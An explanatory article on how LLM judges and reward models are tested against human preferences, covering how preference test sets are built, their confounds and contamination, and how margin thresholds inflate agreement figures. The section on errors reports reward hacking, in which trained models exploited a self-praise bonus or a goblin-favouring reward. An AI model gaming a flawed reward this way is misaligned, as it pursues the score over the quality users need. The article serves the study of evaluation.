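# Testing LLM judges and reward models against human expert preferences: how preference test sets are built and what agreement figures show

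## What LLM judges, reward models and preference test sets are

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted to compare or grade other models' answers. Developers train a reward model to give an answer a single number that stands for human preference, and they use that number mostly while training other models. Both exist because many chatbot requests, such as summarizing a contract or giving advice about a rash, have no answer key. A simple program cannot grade the responses, and paying people to read every one is slow and expensive.

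Researchers test LLM judges and reward models, which stand in for human readers, on a preference test set. This is a fixed collection of answer pairs, each labeled with the answer people preferred. The main result is usually the percentage of pairs on which the judge's or reward model's choice matches the label.

### From two answers to a verdict

The most direct way to get a preference from an LLM judge is to show it both answers at once. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human preferences, reprints an influential early prompt that does this. The prompt contains the user's question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and end with a letter in a fixed format (A, B, or C for a tie).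 A program then extracts the letter as the verdict. Sometimes the model ends in a different format, and no verdict is recorded.

The same prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, but this only partly works. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the prompt, tested three judges on pairs of very similar answers, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs. Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position, whatever its content. To deal with it, Zheng and colleagues ran the judge in both orders and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times; otherwise they recorded a tie. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a preference test set for legal questions, also uses both orders but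 averages the two results.

A judge can also grade one answer at a time. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the higher-rated answer counts as preferred. This saves work when there are many models to compare. Comparing every pair takes 15 match-ups for six models and 1,770 for sixty, while the number of single grades grows in proportion to the number of models. However, two answers of slightly different quality can easily receive the same grade.

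Either method can include a reference solution in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each tried in two orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

### From two scores to a probability

A reward model is usually also built from a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation at the end of the text into one number. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer together and outputs a score, such as 2.1 or −0.4. To get a preference between two answers, the tester scores each separately and picks the one with the higher score.

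The link between these scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. The formula comes from assuming that every answer has a positive strength p and that A's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the formula above.

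Developers use the same quantity to train the model. They take pairs in which people have already chosen an answer and adjust the model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the chosen answer scores 2.5 points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.08. If it scores 1.2 points lower, the penalty is about 1.46, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change it most.

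This procedure does not set a zero point for the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1.8 does not by itself show that an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, concludes that raw scores are not evidence of a reward model's quality. Testers have to look at its accuracy on held-out pairs (pairs not used in its training), how well its probabilities match the real frequencies, and its effects in use. Accuracy on pairs is by far the easiest of these to measure, but it is rather crude, because a lead of 0.01 for the right answer counts as much as a lead of 5.

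The terms "LLM judge" and "reward model" sometimes overlap in the literature. Wu's (2025) survey of the field, *Sailing by the Stars*, calls a model that outputs a number a "scalar reward model" and one that writes out an assessment a "generative reward model", and counts LLM judges among the generative ones. *LegalRewardBench* uses a similar classification and runs both types on the same pairs.

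### Pairs, labels and margins

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one is preferred. If the label comes from a person with professional or research knowledge of the task, it is an expert label. Many datasets store the two answers as "chosen" and "rejected". These names are slightly misleading because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the other answer in the pair, and both may be wrong or both right.

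People can record a preference in more or less detail. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, so the labeller has to favour one answer. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them, which discards the margin, the size of the quality gap between the two answers. If a labeller gives one answer 5 and the other 2, the margin is 3. An automated scorer can also supply a margin. A high-margin pair is one whose margin exceeds a chosen threshold.

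An expert label is still a judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference labels like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people produce them under particular instructions and often under time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. In Zhao's medical example, the preferred answer is more cautious, and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. The label records which answer won but not how much the labeller valued caution over brevity, and a second doctor might weigh the two differently. A judge's result therefore needs to be reported with human-human agreement, the share of pairs on which two people, labelling independently, give the same preference.

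In an invented example, a pharmacist reads two answers to each of five questions about medicines and marks every answer out of ten. The expert label for each pair is the answer with the higher mark, and the margin is the difference between the two marks. An LLM judge and a reward model then evaluate the same five pairs.

| Pair | Pharmacist's marks (A, B) | Expert label | Margin | LLM judge's verdict | Reward model's scores (A, B) | Reward model's preference |
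|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 3 | A | 6 | A | 2.1, −0.4 | A |
| 2 | 4, 8 | B | 4 | B | 0.3, 1.5 | B |
| 3 | 7, 6 | A | 1 | B | 1.2, 0.9 | A |
| 4 | 5, 7 | B | 2 | tie | 1.8, 0.6 | A |
| 5 | 8, 7 | A | 1 | A | 0.7, 1.0 | B |

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the human label. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines it this way, and reward model benchmarks call it accuracy. The reward model matches the pharmacist on 3 of the 5 pairs (1, 2 and 3), so its agreement rate is 60%.

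The LLM judge is harder to score because of its tie on pair 4. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts ties and invalid verdicts as errors, and under that rule the LLM judge also gets 60%. Zheng and colleagues left ties out in one of their two calculations, which here would give the LLM judge 3 out of 4, or 75%, and put it 15 points ahead with the same verdicts. Ties in the human judgments are a separate problem because they leave no preferred answer to match. *DualEval* (2026) avoids this by keeping only the pairs with a clear human winner.

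By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores in the table give A a 57% probability of being preferred on pair 3 and 77% on pair 4. The more confident prediction, for pair 4, is wrong, but the agreement rate does not take confidence into account. All the disagreements with the pharmacist are on close pairs. The LLM judge and the reward model both agree with the pharmacist on pairs 1 and 2, where the margin is at least 4, so each would have scored 100% on a test set containing only those two pairs.

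### Why errors matter

LLM judges decide many published comparisons between models. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) observes that most leaderboards, the public rankings of models, depend on these judges, so a leaderboard risks measuring its judge as much as the systems it ranks. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, start from the fact that replacing the judge can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Using a better judge does not remove the problem. When Yang, Hou and Yang reversed the order of the answers in a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in their panel, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Randomising the order keeps this from systematically favouring one model, but it leaves considerable noise in a close contest.

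During reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward model or LLM judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scorer overrates a feature, answers with that feature will tend to become more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on health questions with an LLM judge's score as the reward, and in one run they added a bonus whenever an answer contained self-praise. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. The bias was artificial, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary judges. In two of the eight combinations of dataset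 and bias that they tried, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company's staff found that a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They had applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, but during training the mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate outside that setting. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a reward that favours confident, wrong medical advice could spread that behaviour in the same way, and it would be harder to notice.

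### Where the practice comes from

People were already using LLMs as judges when Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic comparison with human raters in 2023. They put the 80 two-turn questions of their MT-Bench to six models and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they described as expert-level. GPT-4 agreed with these people about as often as they agreed with one another. Reward models had no public benchmark of their own until 2024. Before that, researchers mostly tested them on validation data left over from earlier training projects, where disagreement among the annotators capped accuracy at between 60% and 70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer, often with a checkable reason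 for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. A reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gets half of them right. An open leaderboard published results for more than 80 models. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), MT-Bench, RewardBench and their recent successors all still use raw agreement as the headline measure.

### The steps of a test

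1. Collect prompts and obtain at least two answers to each.
2. Decide which pairs to keep. Some builders leave this to a selecting scorer, an automated scorer whose scores determine which pairs enter the set.
3. Have experts label the pairs, with at least two people working independently on some of them.
4. Run every judge and reward model on the same pairs, showing the answers to LLM judges in both orders.
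5. Compute the agreement rate under a stated rule for ties. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, often accompanies it.
6. Compare the judges with one another and with human-human agreement.
7. Check whether the result carries over to the job in view, whether that is ranking models or training them.

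## Where the prompts, the answers and the preferred label come from

Builders of preference test sets decide which of two answers is better in quite different ways. Some use the vote of the person who asked the question, some check both answers against an answer key, and some tell a model to write a bad answer, which they then label as the worse one. A judge's agreement rate is how often it matches these labels, so the rates from two test sets can measure different things even when both sets label the better answer "preferred".

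### Votes from chatbot users

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and vote for the better one or for a tie. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used these votes for one of the two parts of their test set, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They started with 50,000 votes on answers from 20 popular, high-ranking models, sampled so that each model appeared about equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, with a little over half in English.

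In this part of PPE, the preferred answer is the one liked better by a single visitor, who had written the prompt. Frick and colleagues did not use expert annotators, and they rejected two common shortcuts. One is to have an LLM judge supply the labels and people check them, which can build the judge's preferences into the test. The other is to create the worse answer deliberately, by damaging the good one or altering the prompt until a model makes a mistake. Such mistakes may not look like the ones models make naturally, which a reward model has to score during training.

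Each label in Frick and colleagues' test set is a single vote by a Chatbot Arena user. It records a real preference about a real request, which is hard to get any other way. But a careless click becomes a wrong label, and there is no second vote from which to calculate human-human agreement. Frick and colleagues rely on the size of the set to average out such noise, and they describe the result as an unbiased estimate of real-world preference. That is a bit generous, because the estimate is at best unbiased for people who use Chatbot Arena, and averaging does not remove the effect of tastes that most of them share.

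### Answers that a program can check

A correctness label records that one answer passed a check and the other failed it, regardless of which one people preferred. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that hard questions need such labels, because crowd workers without the time or expertise to check an answer may pick the one that sounds plausible or is longer. In the paper's scheme, a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only when the answers tie on both. If the question is about the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" because it attempts the question, and "Madrid" beats "Barcelona" because it is correct, even if it is clumsily worded.

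They built JudgeBench as follows:

1. Take hard questions that come with a known answer or a set of tests. The sources are MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), LiveBench (reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests).
2. Have one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times.
3. Grade every answer automatically, and drop any question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
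4. Pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

The automatic checkers sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because of its formatting, so a judge could have picked the preferred answer just by spotting the odd format. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and discarded those where it disagreed with the checker. They then removed some pairs at random to balance the categories, which left 350: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

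Only one model wrote the answers because, with several, the wrong answer would often come from a weaker model and be easy to spot. A judge could also choose based on differences in the models' styles, or favour answers it had written itself.

However, the model that writes the answers may be at a disadvantage as a judge. A question stays in the set only if GPT-4o sometimes gets it wrong, and a model that cannot reliably solve a problem will probably struggle to recognise the right solution. To test this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so which model ranked higher depended on which had written the pairs.

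Three judges that had written neither set also scored 1 to 7 points lower on Claude's pairs, which suggests that those pairs are somewhat harder in general, but this explains only a small part of Claude's 19.5-point drop. GPT-4o's handicap on its own pairs is less clear. It scored 2.7 points lower on Claude's pairs than on its own, while Llama-3.1-70B, the judge closest to it in accuracy, dropped 7.1 points. With a few hundred pairs in each set, that difference of about four points could easily be chance. Still, anyone comparing judges on a set like this should treat the score of the model that wrote the pairs separately.

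The second part of PPE works in a similar way. Frick and colleagues had four smaller models each answer up to 500 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, 32 times per question. They usually dropped a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. If correct answers to a multiple-choice question are rare, one may be a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning, yet it would still be labelled the better answer. This filtering left 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. For judges that compare two answers, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

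Frick and colleagues treat these pairs as preferences by assuming that human experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is plausible for exam questions, though a teacher might well give more credit to a sound derivation with a slip in the last line than to a lucky guess. The bigger limitation is that correctness labels exist only for tasks with an answer key, which a program can usually grade without a judge. A high score on JudgeBench is good evidence that a model can follow a technical argument, but much weaker evidence that it would agree with a lawyer about which of two contract summaries is better.

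### One good answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also aims for labels with an objective basis, but mostly on questions that people really ask. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are requests that users typed to a chatbot, collected with their consent by the WildChat project, and that had not appeared in any public dataset. The researchers sorted the prompts using automatic quality ratings, a topic classifier and reading by hand, and checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluation sets. In five of the six subsets, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones.

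| Subset | Prompts | What makes an answer good | What is wrong with the bad answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is accurate | They contain errors, some natural and some made on instruction | Two LLMs must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | They break the constraint | A program, then reading by hand |
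| Math | 183 | It reaches the right result | They reach wrong results | Majority vote among sampled answers, then reading by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the rubric says to decline | They comply | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then reading by hand |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question | They answer a slightly different question | Spot checks of the method, not of every item |
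| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | They are incorrect | Reading by hand |

The filtering differs by subset. For precise instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, which keeps their general quality roughly equal. Otherwise a poor answer that obeys the constraint might be compared with an excellent one that breaks it, and it is unclear which is better. For factuality, GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. LLM judges therefore supplied the labels for a quarter of the test set, with only spot checks by people, which is close to the practice that Frick and colleagues set out to avoid.

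A reward model scores all four answers and gets the item right only if the good answer has the highest score. Random scoring would therefore get 25% of items right on average, compared with 50% for pairs. The format also lowers the accuracy of judges that do better than chance. Suppose, in Bradley-Terry terms, that the good answer has a strength of 4 and each bad answer a strength of 1. The good answer wins a single pair 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. If the same rule applies to four answers, it comes top 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 57% of the time. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Much of a gap that size can come from the format, so it does not measure how much harder the new prompts are.

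JudgeBench can also have a 25% chance level, for a different reason. Tan and colleagues show each pair to an LLM judge in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as wrong. A judge that flips a coin each time is right in both orders 25% of the time, although their charts mark random guessing at 50%. Order doesn't affect a reward model's verdict, so its chance level is 50%.

The Ties subset contains questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests. Every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5, it passes the first test but fails the second, because "red" is 3 points above "green" while "green" is only half a point above "brown". Training on these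 rewards would push a model to say "red" every time. On the other five subsets, an LLM judge that gives the good answer and one bad answer the same top rating gets half a point, and one that rates all four answers equally gets a quarter.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt.

The labels also reflect decisions that people may disagree with. One Safety prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the good answer is a refusal. Malik and colleagues left out several contested categories of request, but a judge that prefers such a guide to the refusal still loses the point. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much these conventions matter. Its authors used an LLM to write guidance for each subset from 100 labelled examples,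 then added it to the judge's prompt. On the remaining Safety items, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. Its mathematics score also rose by 14 points, so the guidance did more than explain the builders' conventions. Still, the 28-point gain on Safety suggests that the judge could already recognise a refusal and mostly lacked the builders' criteria for when to refuse.

### Worse answers made to order

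The Focus subset, for example, uses prompting to produce a quality difference. An LLM rewrites the user's question slightly, and answers to the rewritten versions become the bad answers to the original. One user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of the bad answers is about the environmental effects of the bombings. Labels like this take almost no work, because the builder already knows which answer came from the altered prompt.

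Builders can also damage the material a model works from. Half of the 1,000 pairs in Long-RewardBench, the test set of *LongRM* (2025), contain two answers by the same model. To make the answers differ in quality, the builders added thousands of tokens (word fragments) of distracting text to the model's input or cut part of the context it needed. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of multi-turn conversations, plants a flaw in one conversation of each pair, and labels the other as preferred.

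This assumes that the flaw is the only important difference, which is not always true. The *RankJudge* team checked 120 pairs by hand, drawn at random from the 703 on which judges disagreed. Some labels were ambiguous or wrong, for example because a conversation contained more than one flaw. These labels were concentrated among the hardest pairs, and the easier pairs had almost none. This makes it harder to compare strong judges, which differ mainly on the hardest pairs.

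Planted errors may also be too easy to find. Malik and colleagues tried building the factuality subset with only natural errors, only planted errors, and a mixture of both. Reward models did worst on the natural errors. This supports Frick and colleagues' objection to synthetic mistakes, but Malik and colleagues kept a mixture because natural errors alone would have given them fewer items.

Another risk is that the bad answers share some quirk of wording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), whose good answers meet the requirements of a particular user, checked for this by training simple classifiers on style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and another used features like sentence length and punctuation. If such a classifier can pick out the good answers, a judge can do so without understanding them. The paper also reran the reward models on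 paraphrased answers and concluded that they were not relying on superficial cues.

*RMGAP* (2026) addresses the problem by making every answer the preferred one for one prompt and a rejected one for three others. It starts with four answers to the same request, each in a different style. An LLM then writes a separate prompt for each answer that asks for that answer's style. A reward model that always favors one style picks the same answer for all four prompts and scores 25%.

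| Design | Source of the label | What agreement measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, user votes | One vote by the person who wrote the prompt | Match with the tastes of Chatbot Arena users | Voters may miss errors, and many favour long answers |
| JudgeBench and PPE, right-wrong pairs | Answer key or tests | Telling a correct answer from an incorrect one | Covers only tasks with an answer key; can handicap the model that wrote the answers |
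| RewardBench 2 | Programs, LLMs and the builders' own reading | Finding the good answer among four | "Good" means something different in each subset |
| Planted flaws and damaged inputs, as in *RankJudge* and *LongRM* | The builder's knowledge of which answer has the defect | Noticing that kind of defect | Artificial errors can be easier than natural ones, and some labels are wrong |
| Matched styles, as in *RMGAP* | A preference written into the prompt | Following a stated preference | An LLM decides which prompt fits which answer |

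None of these labels is an expert label. The closest are the ones that RewardBench 2's builders checked by hand, mostly to confirm whether an answer was right or wrong.

### Length and formatting

A confound is a feature that tends to accompany the preferred answer and lets a judge score well for the wrong reason. Length is the best documented example. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer answer, and it agreed with 59.8% of the user votes. Five of the reward models they tested did worse, and their best combination of LLM judges reached only 68.6%. On the right-wrong pairs, the same rule scored 46%, slightly below chance. A judge that favours long answers will therefore look better against votes than against an answer key. GPT-4o clearly leans this way, since it agreed with 67.7% of votes on the whole set but 52.7% where voters chose the shorter answer.

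Reward models can also learn to favor longer answers, because these are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). But people sometimes prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need, and a single vote does not show whether the preference reflects quality or a bias toward length. The same paper reports that earlier attempts to remove the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

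RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, varies style and content independently. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), its builders start with a good and a bad answer, both detailed and formatted with headings and bullet points, and have an LLM rewrite each as detailed plain text and as a short reply. Pairing the three versions of the good answer with the three of the bad one gives nine pairs. The good answer has the more elaborate style in three pairs, the bad answer does in another three, and the styles match in the rest. A reward model that scores answers by style alone gets the first three right, the next three wrong, and on average half of the rest right, so its expected accuracy is 50%.

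Rewriting can change the content by accident. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoided this by searching real Chatbot Arena votes for conflicts between style and preference. It kept pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. The resulting 1,000 pairs contain no synthetic text. However, a judge that always picks the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so a result on it needs to be read alongside one on ordinary pairs.

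### The model that wrote the answers

Reward models tend to favour answers from the language model they are built on. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and had reward models with different base models rank them. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The effect was slight but statistically significant. If most of the preferred answers in a test set came from Llama, reward models built on Llama would gain an advantage unrelated to how well they judge quality.

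One remedy is to use many writers, as RewardBench 2 does with 20 models. This reduces the advantage of any one model family, but the better answers may still come mainly from the stronger models, and a judge could then gain by recognising their style. JudgeBench avoids this by using a single writer, but that puts the writer at a disadvantage. *LongRM* combines the two approaches. In 500 of its pairs the answers come from different models, and in another 500 both come from the same model. Each item records which model wrote each answer, so a tester can compute results for the two kinds of pair separately. For RewardBench 2's factuality subset, Malik and colleagues compared drawing all four answers from one model with drawing them from several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and the reward models' scores under the two methods correlated above 0.85, so the choice seems to matter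 little, at least for that task.

### Prompts already seen in training

Contamination means that test material has entered a model's training data, on purpose or by accident. A judge that has seen a question and its solution can grade from memory, and one that has trained on the labelled pair may reproduce the label. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination in the mathematics and coding parts of the original RewardBench, where the strongest model reached 97%. The mathematics pairs draw on a dataset widely used to train reward models.

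The usual precaution is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. Lambert lists several overlaps found by searching for eight-token matches, including one between WildChat and some safety evaluations. Such a search will miss a mathematics problem that keeps its wording but has new numbers. Testers also can't run the search without access to the training data, which they normally don't have for commercial judges.

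New prompts are better protection. Malik and colleagues criticise the right-wrong part of PPE for reusing questions from benchmarks that developers also use to test their finished models. JudgeBench takes its largest category from one of those benchmarks. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage and note that they can collect new votes at any time.

The problem has become worse since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) on 20 benchmarks. Given a few examples from a benchmark, some models wrote out other test questions from it, with options and answers. The paper proposes counting every leaked item as wrong without changing the total number of items. A model with 80 correct answers out of 100, ten of them on leaked items, would drop from 80% to 70%. This correction is rather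 harsh for a judge choosing between two answers, because the judge would have got about half of the leaked items right by guessing. The correction also depends on finding the leaks. The user prompts in RewardBench 2 were new in 2025, but a judge trained after their release may have seen them.

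## Selecting pairs by the size of the quality gap

Test set builders usually have more pairs of answers than experts can label. One common way to reduce the number is to keep only high-margin pairs, where one answer is clearly better, because these take less expert time to label reliably. Suppose an expert picks the better answer 90% of the time in a clear pair and 60% of the time in a close one. Labeling the close pair as reliably as one expert labels the clear pair would take a majority vote of about 40 experts.

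But clear pairs are also easier for judges, so dropping the close ones raises a judge's agreement rate without making the judge any better.

### Ways to measure the gap

The simplest margin is a score gap, the difference between the grades of the two answers. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses grades out of 100 from one LLM judge, and *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the grades of three judges. Both papers used the gap to sort their results afterwards, not to choose the pairs, so their results are good evidence of what selection would have done.

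For a reward model, the quality gap is the difference between the rewards it gives two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference into a prediction of how often people should prefer the higher-scored answer. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the accuracy of their preference models roughly followed the formula, as Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. The prediction only works for reward models trained to produce such probabilities. A one-point gap on a different ten-point scale can be much weaker evidence of which answer people prefer.

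A vote gap is the difference in how many people or judges voted for each item. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Both stories in a pair need at least 10 upvotes, and the gap must be at least 25% of the winner's total, so 14 votes against 10 qualifies but 13 against 10 does not. The winner must also have been posted later, because an older story has had more time to collect votes.

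The voters can be LLM judges instead. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, keeps a pair if the judges vote 3–0 and discards it if they split 2–1. As a check, four people annotated 50 pairs of each kind. Where they reached a consensus, the judges' label matched it in 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. These are rough estimates because each is based on at most 50 pairs, but the difference is in the expected direction.

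Finally, experts can state how strongly they prefer one answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes this approach in WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of creative writing pairs. Professional evaluators scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair stayed in only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least 1 point.

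### How agreement rises with the margin

Fan and colleagues had coding agents rebuild 1,000 figures from research papers as editable PowerPoint slides, using ten combinations of model, software and method. GPT-5.4 graded every slide out of 100 for its text, structure, layout, editability and visual detail. People then compared pairs of slides of the same figure, without knowing which agent had made each slide, and chose one or called it a tie. Of 4,270 comparisons, 2,990 had a winner.

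The slide that GPT-5.4 had graded higher was also the human choice in 72.4% of these, with a 95% confidence interval of 70.7% to 74.1%. The rate depends heavily on the margin between the two grades:

| Margin between the grades | Human preferences | Agreement, one grading | Agreement, average of three gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
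| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| All | 2,990 | 72.4% | 75.1% |

(The counts are for one grading. Averaging moves some pairs to another row and leaves out 39 with a margin of exactly zero.)

These figures are enough to work out what a margin threshold would have done. Keeping only margins of 5 or more leaves 2,074 preferences, and the agreement rate becomes

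(816 × 70.2% + 1,258 × 87.0%) / 2,074 = 80.4%

With a threshold of 10, the agreement rate would be 87.0%. The same judge, grading the same slides for the same people, could therefore have a published agreement rate of 72%, 80% or 87%, depending on the threshold. A reader who saw only the 87% figure could not tell that it left out more than half of the comparisons.

The four rows add up to all 2,990 preferences, so the first row must include any pairs that GPT-5.4 graded equally. Equal grades can never match a human choice, so the 46.7% in that row doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 tended to prefer the worse slide. The grades also varied when GPT-5.4 graded the same slide three times, typically with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points, so a 1-point margin could easily reverse on another run. Fan and colleagues treat margins under 2 points as ties for this reason.

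The margins come from GPT-5.4's own grades, so the table partly measures how well the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy. The study also groups pairs by how the slides were made, which doesn't depend on the grades. In 836 of the preferences, the same model made both slides in the same software and only the method differed, so the slides are likely to be close in quality. Agreement on these was 65.1%, against 75.3% on the other 2,154.

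### A model of the effect

A simple model produces the same pattern. Let X be an expert's preference between answers A and B. It is positive if the expert prefers A, negative if the expert prefers B, and further from zero the stronger the preference. Let S be the scorer's margin, with the same signs. Assume that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and that the correlation between them is r. Then

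X = rS + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is standard normal noise, independent of S. It stands for everything that affects the expert's choice and that the scorer misses, including the expert's own inconsistency.

Suppose the scorer prefers A by a margin s. The expert agrees if X is positive, which happens if the noise is not negative enough to cancel rs. The probability is

agreement at margin s = Φ(r|s| / √(1 − r²))

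where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At a margin of zero this is 50% however good the scorer is, and it approaches 100% as the margin grows, provided that r is positive.

Averaging over all margins gives

overall agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine comes from geometry. If S and Z are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. S is positive on one half of the plane, and X is positive on another half, rotated from the first by an angle that depends on r. Overall agreement is the share of directions in which S and X are both positive or both not.

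For r = 0.6, agreement is 70.5% over all pairs and averages about 88% on the quarter with the largest margins. The table below gives the averages for four values of r, with the pairs sorted by margin into quarters.

| Correlation r | All pairs | Smallest margins | Second quarter | Third quarter | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.1% | 53% | 58% | 65% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 70.5% | 55% | 64% | 75% | 88% |
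| 0.8 | 79.5% | 58% | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 63% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |

The model fits the PowerPoint data well. An overall agreement of 72.4% corresponds to r = 0.65. From r and the sizes of the four margin groups, the model predicts agreement of 52%, 59%, 69% and 86%. The observed rates were 47%, 58%, 70% and 87%. Only the first prediction, for the group with equal grades, is clearly off.

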